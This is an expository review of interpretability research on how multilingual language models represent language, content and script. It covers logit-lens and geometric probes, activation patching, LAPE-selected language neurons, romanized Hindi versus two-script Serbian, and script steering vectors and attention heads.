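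A small change to the example explains the high cosines between unrelated sentences. If all four points get a third coordinate of 20, for something that all text has in common, English A has a cosine of 0.88 with its translation, 0.86 with the unrelated Spanish sentence and 0.98 with the unrelated English one. All three are high, although the third coordinate carries no information about what any sentence means. Translations also often differ in their number of tokens, and *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) warns that the cosine between hidden states averaged over a text depends on the text's length when the states share a common direction.

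The example also shows that a figure as high as 99% is possible even when content matters more than language. If we stretch the content coordinate tenfold, English A moves to (5, 20), Spanish A to (−5, 20) and English B to (5, −20). English A is now four times as close to its translation as to English B, so content clearly matters more. But English A is still nearer the English mean (20) than the Spanish one (22.4). Averaging over many sentences cancels out their content, so even a small, consistent difference between languages is enough to put every sentence nearest its own language's mean. Martins and Dunn conclude that language is the major factor organizing the space. Their count shows a consistent difference between languages, but to rank language against content they would have to compare a sentence's distance to its translation with its distance to other sentences in the same language.

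Real languages differ by more than a shift. Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020), in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, tried the subtraction on two models of the older, gap-filling type. For each sentence in one of six languages, they searched for the nearest sentence in another language and checked whether it was the translation:

| | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
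| Translation found, original hidden states | 77.6% | 88.3% |
| Translation found, language means subtracted | 83.8% | 92.3% |
| Translation found, learned linear map | 98.3% | 99.6% |
| Language identified, original hidden states | 96.0% | 95.0% |
| Language identified, language means subtracted | 85.3% | 84.6% |

Subtracting the means helps, but only modestly. Libovický and colleagues did far better with a linear map fitted to a small set of translations, so the content of the two languages does match, but aligning it takes more than shifting one language's points onto the other's. The language was also still detectable after the subtraction. In mBERT, the accuracy of a classifier choosing among 73 languages fell only from 96.0% to 85.3%. *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) therefore describes each language by its mean together with the directions in which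 its texts vary most. In the deeper layers of the model it examines, languages differ mainly in their means, which is closer to the two-coordinate example.

### Which language do the middle layers resemble?

Researchers who agree that language is present in the middle layers can still disagree about which language it is. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same hidden states, in models of about 7 to 9 billion parameters. The first was the logit lens. The second was the tuned lens, which first applies a learned correction to make an intermediate hidden state resemble a final one. With both lenses, they generated short continuations from intermediate layers and used a separate program to identify the language. The third method used only the geometry of the hidden states. For each layer, they fitted a bell-shaped distribution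 to each language's hidden states, then calculated which distribution a new hidden state most probably belonged to.

On exam-style questions in ten languages other than English, the ordinary logit lens gave much more weight to English than did the tuned lens and the geometric method, which both favoured the language of the question. The gap was widest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1.

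A numerical example shows how the two methods can label the same hidden state differently. Let the first coordinate be positive for English and negative for Chinese, and let the second be the strength of the concept "flower". Suppose the output vector for "flower" is (0.5, 1) and the one for 花 is (−0.5, 0.5), so that the English word is tied more strongly to the concept, as Wendler and colleagues propose. A hidden state at (−1, 4) is on the Chinese side, so the geometric method would label it Chinese. The logit lens uses dot products, which are 3.5 for "flower" and 2.5 for 花, so it shows English. If later layers move the state to (−5, 4), the scores become 1.5 and 4.5, and the model writes 花 without having translated anything into English.

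Neither answer can be assumed correct, because each method can mislead. The tuned lens learns to predict the model's final output, so it can replace traces of English with the language of the answer, which is why Wendler and colleagues avoided it. The geometric method can mistake script or tokenization for language. The logit lens fails in some models, as the symbols in BLOOM suggest, and it sometimes shows romanized words, as in the Hindi example from *The Latin Substrate*. Bayazit and colleagues point out that there is no known correct answer to check a method against, and they did not test whether changing the hidden states changes the output.

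The pattern also varied between models. By the geometric method, Aya-23 moved towards English for some layers, then away again, while Apertus, the most multilingual of the main models, moved almost entirely towards languages other than English. In OLMo-2, the languages stayed apart through nearly all the layers. In the two models with public training snapshots, the geometric method and the logit lens seldom identified the same language at any stage. Whether a model appears to "think in English" therefore depends on the method as well as the model.

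### What does the model use?

A classifier can recover the language at layer 8 even if layer 8 doesn't use it. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so information that enters with the first tokens stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The model also has to represent the language somewhere to answer in it. We should therefore expect Martins and Dunn's classifier to score high even if the layers that process content don't use language information at all. Researchers have to change the hidden states to find out whether those layers use it.

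If the middle layers share meaning across languages, steering with English words should shift the sentiment of text in other languages. Wu and colleagues tested this by subtracting the hidden state for "Bad" from that for "Good" and adding the difference while Llama-3 continued Spanish and Chinese texts. They call the steering consistently successful, but the effects were small. In Spanish, it raised average sentiment from 0.143 to 0.159, and reversing the subtraction lowered it to 0.139. In Chinese, average sentiment was 0.178 without steering, 0.179 with positive steering and 0.161 with negative steering. All four changes are smaller than the standard deviation across ten runs. Steering towards positive sentiment with Chinese words lowered sentiment.

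Wu and colleagues' experiments outside natural language worked better. In Python, "range(5)" and "range(0, 5)" mean the same thing. When the researchers added the difference between the output vectors for the English words "start" and "end", Llama-2 wrote the longer form in up to 67% of cases where it would have written the shorter one. This shows that directions tied to English words affect how the model handles code, but it is weaker evidence about Spanish or Chinese.

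Better evidence about languages comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy a hidden state from one run of a model into another. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B two prompts, one to translate "book" from German into Italian and one to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the hidden state of the last token from the first run into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied it at any layer up to 11, the model still gave the Chinese for "lemon". Between layers 12 and 16 it answered "limone", the Italian for "lemon". From about layer 16 it answered "libro", the Italian for "book".

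The language of the answer therefore reaches the last token before the concept does, and over a range of layers one can change without the other. The order may depend on the task, since Dumas and colleagues cite a study of factual questions that found the reverse.

This result has two possible explanations. The model could hold a concept in a form common to all languages, or it could hold a French version of "lemon" and have a separate procedure for turning French versions into Chinese words. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for one concept over prompts in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian. They put the average in place of the French word in the French-to-Chinese prompt. A procedure made for French versions should work poorly on such a mixture. Instead, the model gave the correct Chinese word with a *higher* probability than when they copied the concept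 from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages did not produce this gain. The result held in five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B.

In the two-coordinate example, averaging English A and Spanish A gives (0, 2), which is the content alone. The experiment shows that real models can work from something like this average. But the hidden state for a French word may contain more than a concept and a general marker of French. The experiment doesn't rule out a third part specific to that concept in French, such as a second meaning of the word. Averaging over five languages would shrink that part, which could be why translation improved.

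In 2025, researchers at Anthropic made similar changes inside Claude 3.5 Haiku using learned features like those of an SAE. They asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and identified separate groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), the operand ("small") and the language. Then they swapped one group at a time:

- Replacing the "opposite" features with "synonym" features from an English prompt made the model give a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used.
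- Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot", also from an English prompt, produced the opposite of "hot" in the right language.
- Replacing the features that detect the language changed the language of the answer and kept its meaning.

The first swap worked only when the researchers raised the synonym features well above their usual activation. The answers began to change at about four times the usual level, and the researchers used six times. The shared features were also only part of the mechanism. Of the 27 features in the groups the researchers labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified diagrams of all three.

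They also compared the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on translations of the same paragraphs. The overlap was low at the beginning and end of the model and higher in the middle. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more features across languages than a smaller model did, and the increase was especially large between languages with different scripts. This suggests that some of the separation found in small models shrinks with scale.

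English was still privileged. The features for "large" that worked in every language had a stronger direct effect on the English word than on its French or Chinese equivalents, which depended more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language. The effect of the same content therefore depends on the language of the answer, which is a mild form of functional entanglement.

These interventions are good evidence that models use representations of content that work across languages, even though the language can be identified from the same hidden states. But they test only single words and simple relations. Dumas and colleagues left out concepts closely tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. For whole sentences, most of the evidence still comes from similarity measures and classifiers, so it is unclear how much the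 middle layers' representation of a sentence's meaning depends on its language.

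## Do language features follow the language or its script?

Most languages have one usual script, so a unit that is active mostly on Hindi could be responding to the language or only to Devanagari letters. Researchers separate the two by writing the same sentences in two scripts and comparing which units are active. Their results look contradictory. Verma and colleagues found that switching scripts replaces most of a model's language-associated units, but two studies of Serbian, which people write in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, found that most active features stay the same.

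### How researchers pick out language-associated units

The usual method comes from Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*. A neuron, in their sense, is one of the numbers that a feed-forward block computes between reading the hidden state and adding its result back. It is active on a token when that number is above zero. They ran Wikipedia text in up to seven languages through several models and recorded pₖ, the share of tokens in language k on which each neuron was active. From these shares they computed the language activation probability entropy, or LAPE:

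qₖ = pₖ / (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)

LAPE = −(q₁ ln q₁ + q₂ ln q₂ + … + qₙ ln qₙ)

The first line scales the shares so that they add up to 1. The second takes their entropy, which is 0 if the neuron is active in only one language and ln n, the maximum, if it is equally active in all n languages.

Suppose a neuron is active on 40% of Hindi tokens and on 2% of the tokens in each of four other languages. Dividing each share by their sum, 0.48, gives a q of 0.833 for Hindi and 0.042 for each of the others. Hindi contributes 0.152 to the entropy and each other language contributes 0.132, for a total of about 0.68 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). The maximum for five languages is ln 5, or 1.61, so this neuron's activity is strongly concentrated in one language.

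A neuron active on 0.4% of Hindi tokens and 0.02% of tokens in other languages would get the same score, although it is rarely active. Tang and colleagues therefore also required a neuron to be active often in at least one language. In Llama-2 70B, the threshold was 51.5% of tokens. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest scores, about 23,000 out of 2.29 million. Setting the neurons for one language to zero mainly harmed the model's predictions in that language.

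*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa et al., 2025) adapted the score to SAE features. It considered only features that, in at least one language, were active on more than 10% of the tokens and in at least 98% of the examples. This filter excludes features for topics such as rain, because most sentences are not about rain. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features passed the filter and were each specific to one of 15 languages.

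A low LAPE score shows that a unit is active mostly on text in one language, but not why. Early results suggested that script was part of the reason. Tang and colleagues found that Chinese and Japanese shared about 25% of their neurons, probably because they share characters. When they switched off the neurons for Simplified Chinese, Llama-2 70B answered a question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) applied LAPE to ParsBERT, a model trained only on Persian, and found many neurons for Japanese but few or none for English, French, German or Turkish. Because ParsBERT was not trained on Japanese, those neurons are more likely to respond to unusual characters than to the language. The other four languages all use Latin letters, so a neuron that responds to Latin letters is active on all of them and has a high LAPE score.

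### Hindi in Latin letters

Verma and colleagues tested the role of script directly, using professionally translated sentences in 11 languages from the FLORES+ collection. They used ICU, a software library that transliterates by fixed rules, to romanize the text of the nine languages that do not use Latin letters. One romanized version kept diacritics, such as the line over ā, and another dropped them. They then selected language-associated units separately from the native text and from each romanized version, and compared the resulting sets. They did this for neurons and for SAE features of the feed-forward blocks, in two Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters.

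The three sets for Hindi did not coincide, as they would if the units tracked Hindi itself. Across languages, the overlap between native and romanized sets was typically below 0.3. Romanized sets had close to zero overlap with the English set, so the models do not treat Hindi as English just because it is in Latin letters. Even the two romanized versions, which differ only in diacritics, had little more in common with each other.

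Verma and colleagues call the native and romanized sets nearly disjoint, which fits the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, better than the larger Llama 3 8B. The overlap between the sets (Jaccard index, J) was about 0.11 in the smaller model and 0.25 in the larger. Two sets of equal size share 2J/(1 + J) of their members, so a substantial minority of the units, about 20% in the smaller model and 40% in the larger, were shared between the two scripts. Two sets that each contained a random 1% of the neurons would have an overlap of only about 0.005.

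In Llama 3.2 1B, the overlap between neuron sets peaked at about 0.3 around layer 9 of 16, while the overlap between sets of SAE features stayed low throughout. Verma and colleagues conclude that tokenization alone does not explain the separation. But the residual stream carries information about the input tokens into later layers, so a unit in layer 9 could still be responding to those tokens.

A model could also use different units for romanized text simply because it does not understand it. Verma and colleagues checked this by having the models translate both versions into English. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which measures similarity to a reference translation:

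| Language | Llama 3.2 1B, native | Llama 3.2 1B, romanized | Llama 3 8B, native | Llama 3 8B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 |

The larger Llama model understood romanized Russian almost as well as Cyrillic, yet Verma and colleagues report that its units for the two scripts also stayed separate. Poor comprehension therefore cannot fully explain the separation in Russian, though it remains a plausible explanation for Japanese, and for Hindi in the 1-billion-parameter model, which most of the detailed results come from.

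Changing word order had much less effect. When Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence and selected units again, the overlap with the original set was often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Korean, but lower for the SAE features of several languages written in Latin letters. The units evidently depend more on which words and characters appear than on sentence structure. However, the comparison with romanization is uneven, because shuffling keeps nearly all the tokens and romanization replaces nearly all of them. The shuffling result is most useful as a guide to how high an overlap to expect, since the procedure does not return exactly the same units even when the words are the same.

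The units that survive romanization seem to carry more information about the languages. For every unit, Verma and colleagues tried to predict a language's family, syntax and sound system, as described in the lang2vec database, from the unit's average activation on that language. They tested the predictions on languages they had left out. Units that were in both the native and the romanized sets gave the best predictions. Because the researchers took the best result over many properties and had few languages to fit, chance could inflate the scores, but it should inflate them for every group of units.

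### What the units do

To find out which units the models depend on, Verma and colleagues changed activations while the models processed 100 sentences per language. They measured the effect by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. A ratio of perplexity after the change to perplexity before it above 1 means the change made the text harder to predict.

They treated the units from the two experiments differently. For those from the romanization experiment, they replaced the activations on Hindi text with the averages for English text, and the other way round. For those from the shuffling experiment, they set the activations to zero. These are the perplexity ratios:

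| Units changed | Text | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In native and romanized sets | English | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| In native and romanized sets | Hindi | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| In native set only | English | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| In native set only | Hindi | 0.31 | 7.74 |
| In original and shuffled sets | English | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| In original and shuffled sets | Hindi | 2.79 | 4.35 |
| In original set only | English | 0.96 | 0.83 |
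| In original set only | Hindi | 1.08 | 0.86 |

Changing equal numbers of random neurons gave ratios between 0.95 and 1.06.

The smaller model's perplexity ratio fell to 0.31 because many of its continuations switched from Hindi to fluent English, which the model predicts more easily. The ratio therefore doesn't show that the model became three times better at Hindi after losing its Hindi units. Replacing the activations of those units with English averages in effect marks the input as English.

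This explanation works only if the perplexity was measured on text that the model wrote itself. On a fixed Hindi text, a model that favours English gives the Hindi words lower probabilities, so its perplexity rises. In Llama 3 8B, the same change raised perplexity to 7.74 times normal. Verma and colleagues attribute this rise to switches into other languages, such as Bengali. Both results suggest that these units help keep the model in Hindi, but the size of the ratio is a poor measure of how well the model handles the language.

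The perplexity figures are another reason not to rely much on the exact ratios. In the 1-billion-parameter model, replacing the native-only English units raised perplexity by 1,177 on average, at a ratio of 1.50. This implies a normal perplexity of about 2,400 on English sentences, where a working model should score in the tens, so there is probably an error in the calculation. In Gemma 2 2B, even the random controls were unstable. Switching off random neurons cut perplexity on English to 0.31 times its normal value in one test and raised it on Chinese to 3.15 times in another.

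Verma and colleagues conclude that generation depends most on units unaffected by surface changes. In the Llama models, this holds for Hindi when the word order changes. The results for script point the other way, since the units shared by native and romanized text had little effect and the native-only units had a large one. In the paper's appendix, they also conclude that units tied to script matter most. Group size may contribute to the difference in effect, because an overlap of 0.11 between sets of equal size means that four times as many units are native-only as shared. The random controls do not correct for this imbalance.

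The generated text is clearer evidence of a link with script. When Verma and colleagues switched off the units that survive shuffling, the smaller Llama mixed scripts within single words. It wrote the Hindi for "tenants" as किरायedarों, with "edar" in Latin letters in the middle. The letters still spell the right Hindi word, so only the script was wrong. Switching off random neurons did not cause this.

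### Serbian in two native scripts

Serbian allows a more natural comparison. According to *A Survey of Resources and Methods for Natural Language Processing of Serbian* (Marovac, Avdić and Milošević, 2023), it is the only European language whose speakers use two official scripts. A fixed table converts one script into the other, so a sentence can change script while its language, wording and meaning stay the same.

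In March 2026, Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, compared 30 sentences, their paraphrases and unrelated sentences in five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. For each text, Karne passed the hidden state of the last token through an SAE and recorded every active feature, whether or not it had anything to do with language. Averaged over models and layers, the overlaps were:

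| Texts compared | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Same sentence in Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Sentence in one script, paraphrase in the other | 0.47 |
| Unrelated Serbian sentences in different scripts | 0.28 |
| Unrelated Serbian and English sentences | 0.19 |

A paraphrase in the same script had an overlap of about 0.54 with the original, so changing a few words altered the active features slightly more than changing every letter. The overlap between the same sentence in the two scripts rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest. Over the same range, the overlap between unrelated sentences in different scripts fell from about 0.42 to 0.21, so the rise does not come from features that are active on everything.

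The larger study, Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, followed in June. It used 300 FLORES+ sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the paraphrases, and native speakers checked and corrected them. The main model was Gemma-3-27B, with a dictionary of 16,384 features at each of its 62 layers. The last column below converts each overlap into the fraction of features that two sets of equal size would share:

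| What differs | Texts compared | Overlap | Features shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian in Cyrillic and Latin | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English sentence and paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| Script, language and wording | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |
| Meaning as well | English sentence and unrelated Russian one | 0.13 | 23% |

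The row for language includes a change of wording, since a Russian translation uses different words from the Serbian original. The row for wording comes from English rather than Serbian, but script and wording rank in the same order in the March study.

Script matters more in the later layers. The overlap between Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic stayed high through most of the model and dropped sharply near the output. The overlap from meaning alone peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers. Karne also found that individual features for a topic missed that topic more often in Cyrillic text than in Latin text, mainly in later layers.

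The results do not depend on one model or on a close match in the number of tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, with a different kind of SAE, the overlap between scripts was lower, at 0.48, but changing the script still disturbed the features least. The Cyrillic sentences averaged 45 tokens and the Latin ones 39.5, but this difference explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap from sentence to sentence.

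### Are the two groups measuring the same features?

The most important difference is that Verma and colleagues examined only units selected for their association with a language, while Karne counted every feature active on a sentence. A text in the June study had about 22 active features at layer 31. Suppose 19 of them respond to meaning, grammar or punctuation and stay active when the script changes. The other three are language-associated, and three different ones replace them in the other script. The overlap between the full sets is then 19/25, or 0.76, close to what Karne measured. The overlap between the language-associated features is 0/6, even lower than Verma and colleagues found.

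The same model could therefore produce both results. Karne's high overlaps are also not evidence that language features follow the language, because most of the shared features may have nothing to do with language.

Karne's comparison of unrelated sentences is more informative. Two Serbian sentences in different scripts had an overlap of 0.28, against 0.19 for a Serbian and an English sentence. The Serbian pairs share neither content nor script, so the extra overlap probably comes from features that respond to Serbian in either script, or to grammar that English lacks. The difference shrinks as models grow, from about 0.17 in the smallest to 0.05 in the largest. The extra overlap is therefore some evidence that some features follow the language across scripts, but it is weak in the largest model, which has the highest overlap for identical sentences.

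### Is romanized text just unusual?

Karne offers another explanation for the conflict. Models rarely see machine-romanized text, so romanizing a text changes both its script and how natural it is. By contrast, people write Serbian in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a model will have seen both, although one estimate puts usage at about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic.

People write Hindi in Latin letters differently from ICU. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) gives "sampoorn" and "samporan" as two spellings people use for the Hindi word for "complete". ICU gives each word a single spelling by rule, and one of the versions Verma and colleagues used adds diacritics that most people leave out. The low overlap between their two romanized versions fits this explanation, because both use Latin letters and differ mainly in how unusual they look.

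Unfamiliarity alone does not easily explain the low overlap in romanized Russian. Verma and colleagues say that the separation persists even where the model understands the romanized text almost as well as the original. But a model can understand a spelling it has rarely seen, so good translations do not prove that the text is familiar. The overlap did rise with model size, as it did in Serbian.

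### Does the selection procedure exaggerate the change?

LAPE describes a unit's activity over a whole collection of texts, and it depends on which other languages are in that collection. Verma and colleagues romanized all nine languages with non-Latin scripts before selecting units again, so both Hindi and the languages they compared it with had changed. For example, Hindi and Urdu are closely related and share many words, but Hindi uses Devanagari and Urdu uses a form of the Arabic script, so they look much more alike in Latin letters.

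Suppose the neuron from the first example is active on 40% of Hindi tokens in either script. If it also becomes active on 40% of Urdu tokens when Urdu is written in Latin letters, its entropy rises from 0.68 to 0.97. It may then no longer be among the lowest 1%, although its response to Hindi has not changed.

This happens in practice with English. Verma and colleagues found English neurons that the procedure selected only in the native run, even though romanization leaves English text almost untouched. Nearly all of these must have dropped out of the romanized run because the text in the other languages had changed. For instance, a neuron for Latin letters helps to distinguish English from Russian only while Russian is in Cyrillic.

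The cut-offs can also make a small change look like a complete one. With a cut-off of 98%, an SAE feature that is active in 98.5% of native-script sentences and 97.5% of romanized ones is in the first set but not the second. Karne's method also has a cut-off, since it counts a feature as either active on a text or not, but it does not require a feature to stay above a fixed rate over hundreds of sentences.

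Karne's figure of 0.73 may overstate how similar the two scripts look in the middle of a sentence, because it comes from the hidden state of the last token. Most FLORES+ sentences end in a full stop, which is the same in both scripts. The state at the full stop contains information about the whole sentence, but features that respond to the letters of the current token should not be active there. Comparisons with unrelated sentences remain fair, since those end in full stops too. LAPE, by contrast, counts every token, including those whose letters changed. When Karne averaged over all tokens instead, changing the script still disturbed the features least, but the overlaps were no longer clearly separate from those of unrelated sentences.

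### Does the part of the model matter?

Verma and colleagues looked inside the feed-forward blocks, while Karne looked at the residual stream. A layer could add very different vectors to the residual stream for two scripts while the running sum stays similar.

This may account for some of the gap, but native and romanized text differ in the residual stream too, not only in the feed-forward blocks. *The Latin Substrate* compared hidden states, averaged over tokens, for native and romanized versions of the same FLORES sentences. Their cosine similarity fell with depth, and a probe could tell the two scripts apart almost perfectly in the later layers. The two versions can still share many features, for the same reason that the middle layers can hold both language and shared content.

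Of these explanations, the choice of units accounts for the most, because it would produce a large gap even with the same model, layers and sentences. Changing the comparison languages must also have lowered the overlaps that Verma and colleagues report, as the English neurons show. We don't know how much of the rest comes from unfamiliar spelling, because no one has applied LAPE to a language with two native scripts while keeping the other languages unchanged.

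### An experiment that would decide

The deciding experiment would be to select language-associated units for Serbian twice in the same model, once from Latin text and once from Cyrillic, while keeping all other languages in their usual scripts. Those languages should include Russian and Bulgarian, so that a unit for Cyrillic letters in general gets a high entropy, and Polish or Czech, so that a unit for Slavic words in Latin letters does too. They should not include Croatian or Bosnian. Marovac and colleagues note that these differ little from Serbian, so a unit for Serbian would also be active on them and could fail the selection.

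Selecting units separately from two halves of the Latin text would show how much overlap to expect when only the sentences differ. If the overlap between Latin and Cyrillic is close to that, language-associated units follow the language, and the low overlaps for Hindi came from unusual spelling or the changed comparison languages. If it is far lower, while the full sets of active features on the same sentences still overlap at around 0.7, the units follow the script even when both scripts are natural, and the choice of units explains the conflicting results. Repeating the test with SAEs for the feed-forward blocks and for the residual stream would show whether the result depends on the part of the model.

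Overlap alone cannot show whether the model uses the same units for both scripts. To test this, researchers could switch off the units selected from Serbian text in Latin script and measure how well the model predicts the same sentences in Latin and Cyrillic. If the units follow the language, predictions should worsen about equally in both scripts. Researchers should measure perplexity only on the fixed Serbian text, so that a switch to English counts as a failure.

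Punjabi could serve as a second test, because people write it in two native scripts, Gurmukhi and Shahmukhi, and also in Latin letters. Comparing the native scripts with each other and with Latin would help to separate the effect of changing the script from the effect of using an unusual one. Researchers would first have to check how well the model understands each version. In *Not Truly Multilingual* (2026), GPT-4o answered 74.1% of text-only questions correctly in Gurmukhi and 62.4% in Latin letters.

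## How does a model choose a script, and can the choice be changed alone?

Comparing features shows how differently a model represents two scripts, but not what makes it write in one rather than the other. To find out, researchers have traced how words take on a script across the layers, then changed the hidden states to see whether the script can change without anything else changing.

### Latin letters on the way to other scripts

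In the logit-lens example with the Hindi word for "rain", Latin-letter pieces of the word appeared before the Devanagari ones. Saji, Husain and colleagues call this latent romanization in *RomanLens* (2025). They had models translate, repeat or fill in words in seven languages with non-Latin scripts, and applied the logit lens to the last ten layers. At each step in writing a word, they checked whether a piece of its romanized form had a probability above 0.1. The latent fraction is the share of steps at which this happens. If a word takes five tokens and a romanized piece passes the threshold at one of them, the latent fraction is 0.2.

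Romanized pieces turned up in every language except Chinese, but at most steps the lens showed none. When Gemma-2 9B translated from English, the latent fraction in most languages was no more than 0.01 for the first token of a word and 0.2 for the last. Saji and colleagues suggest that by the last token the model has determined the word a few layers early, so the lens shows it before the model converts it to the target script.

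*The Latin Substrate* repeats the count for transliteration, using about 130 Malayalam words that five models had to rewrite in Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic or Greek letters. Romanized pieces appeared in the upper layers for all five scripts, and more often than in the tasks of Saji and colleagues. The models weren't copying them, since neither the Malayalam word nor the answer was in Latin letters. But transliteration depends on how a word sounds, and Latin-letter tokens may be the lens's closest match for a representation of sound. Neither paper removed the romanized form to see whether the model could still write the word. *Scripts Through Time* (2026), a survey of transliteration research, calls the observation "nascent".

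Saji and colleagues also tested whether the script of the input affects the concept the model takes from it. They copied the hidden states for a Hindi word into a prompt that asked for the Italian translation of a Malayalam word. The model then gave the Italian for the Hindi word, with almost the same probability whether the Hindi was in Devanagari or in Latin letters. This seems to conflict with the poor translations of romanized Hindi that Verma and colleagues got, but they tested whole sentences in Llama models, while Saji and colleagues tested single common words in Gemma-2 9B.

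### Steering the script

To change the script of the output, *The Latin Substrate* steers with a mean difference. The researchers took 900 sentences in Hindi and Arabic, each in its native script and in Latin letters, and computed for every layer

v = (mean of romanized − mean of native) / length of that difference

Both means cover the same sentences, so what remains is mostly script, plus any other differences between the two versions, such as their number of tokens.

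The Fisher ratio divides the squared distance between two group means by the spread within the groups. It peaked in the later layers, in line with the falling cosine similarity between the scripts. Probe accuracy is harder to interpret. In Llama 3.1 8B it started near chance, even though the two versions share hardly any tokens. In the Aya Expanse models it was high in most layers. The researchers attributed the high accuracy to overfitting, but the difference in tokens could also explain it.

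They then added α × v to the hidden states at every layer to switch from the native script to Latin letters, or subtracted it to switch the other way, while the model answered 70 questions it had not seen before. An α of 0.25 was enough to switch most answers in both directions. This is a larger change than it looks, because the additions build up in the residual stream. Over the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, they could add up to a total α of 8 if all the vectors pointed the same way.

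In one example, the prompt was a question in Devanagari about how to improve time management. The steered model gave a list of tips in romanized Hindi, starting "Aapke samay prabandhan kaushal ko sudharne ke liye" ("to improve your time management skills"). Switching from Latin letters to the native script worked more reliably than the reverse, and at lower steering strengths.

### What the vector encodes

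The researchers next averaged the Hindi and Arabic vectors and tried the result on 18 other languages. Steering towards Latin letters worked for most of the non-Latin scripts, including Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and Chinese characters. Steering away from Latin letters only occasionally moved answers out of Latin script, and the new script varied. Polish shifted towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic.

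If the vector encoded Devanagari and Arabic letters specifically, Polish text should have shifted towards one of those scripts. The researchers conclude that the vector encodes a coarse distinction between Latin and non-Latin scripts. Suppose each script has a score and the model writes in the one with the highest. For a Polish text, the scores might be 5 for Latin, 3 for Cyrillic and 1 for Arabic, and for a French text 5, 1 and 3. Lowering the Latin score by 3 switches the Polish text to Cyrillic and the French text to Arabic. For romanized Hindi, Devanagari has the second-highest score, so the same edit looks like a precise switch to the native script. Steering towards Latin is unambiguous because there is only one Latin script.

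Switching to the second-highest script may also switch the answer to a language usually written in that script. For this test the researchers identified scripts by character codes alone, so a Russian answer to a Polish question would count as a switch to Cyrillic, and an English answer to a question in a non-Latin script would count as a switch to Latin letters. French has no established spelling in Arabic letters, and Indonesian has none in Thai letters, so some of these answers were probably in the Arabic and Thai languages. The transfer results therefore show that the direction affects script in many languages, but not that it leaves the language unchanged.

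Script is easier to isolate in speech recognition, because the recording fixes the language and the words. Shim, Choi and colleagues (2026) built script vectors in the same way for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, in *Linear Script Representations in Speech Foundation Models Enable Zero-Shot Transliteration*. A romanization vector from Serbian made Whisper write spoken Hindi and Russian in Latin letters with 69% and 67% accuracy, measured by how closely the characters matched a rule-based romanization. A Cyrillic vector made it write spoken Italian in Cyrillic with 43% accuracy, but accuracy was lower for most other languages.

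These scores probably understate the results, because Whisper often spelled words by sound, while the rules convert them letter by letter. For example, it wrote the Japanese topic particle as "wa", as it is pronounced, while the rules give "ha". A script vector can therefore produce Italian in Cyrillic, a combination that must be rare in Whisper's training data, when something else, such as a recording, determines the words. A text model answering an open question has no recording to keep its answer in Polish.

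### Five attention heads

The steering vector changes every layer, so it does not show which parts of the model normally set the script. *The Latin Substrate* looks for these parts among the attention heads. Each attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, each adding a vector to the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads in total.

The researchers used 50 pairs of prompts, each with the same text in native script and in Latin letters. They ran the model on both, then ran it again on one prompt with a single head's output at the last token replaced by that head's output from the other. They measured the effect by the script margin, m:

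m = ln(sum of eᶻ over native-script tokens) − ln(sum of eᶻ over Latin-script tokens)

Δm = m with the head patched − m without

Here z is the model's score for a candidate next token, and a token's script is that of its first character. Since probabilities are proportional to eᶻ, m is the log odds that the next token is in the native script. For example, if the model gives native-script tokens a 10% chance and Latin ones 90%, m is −2.2. A Δm of 2 then raises the chance of native script to 45%, while a Δm of 0.3 raises it only to 13%.

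Those two values are roughly the largest effects in each direction. When the researchers patched native-script outputs into romanized prompts, a few heads in the later layers had effects of up to about 2, and most had almost none. In the reverse direction, no head stood out, and the effects were at most about 0.3.

They ranked the heads by the sum of their absolute effects in both directions and patched the top ones together while the model wrote answers. For Hindi, the top five are in layers 20, 24, 26 and 30. The table gives the share of answers that changed script:

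| Top five heads patched | First token only | Throughout the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Latin to Devanagari | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Devanagari to Latin | 0.04 | 0.77 |

Five random heads, or the five lowest-ranked, never changed the script. Smaller groups from the top five also mostly failed to change it. The gap between the two columns suggests that the model sets the script at each token rather than once at the start.

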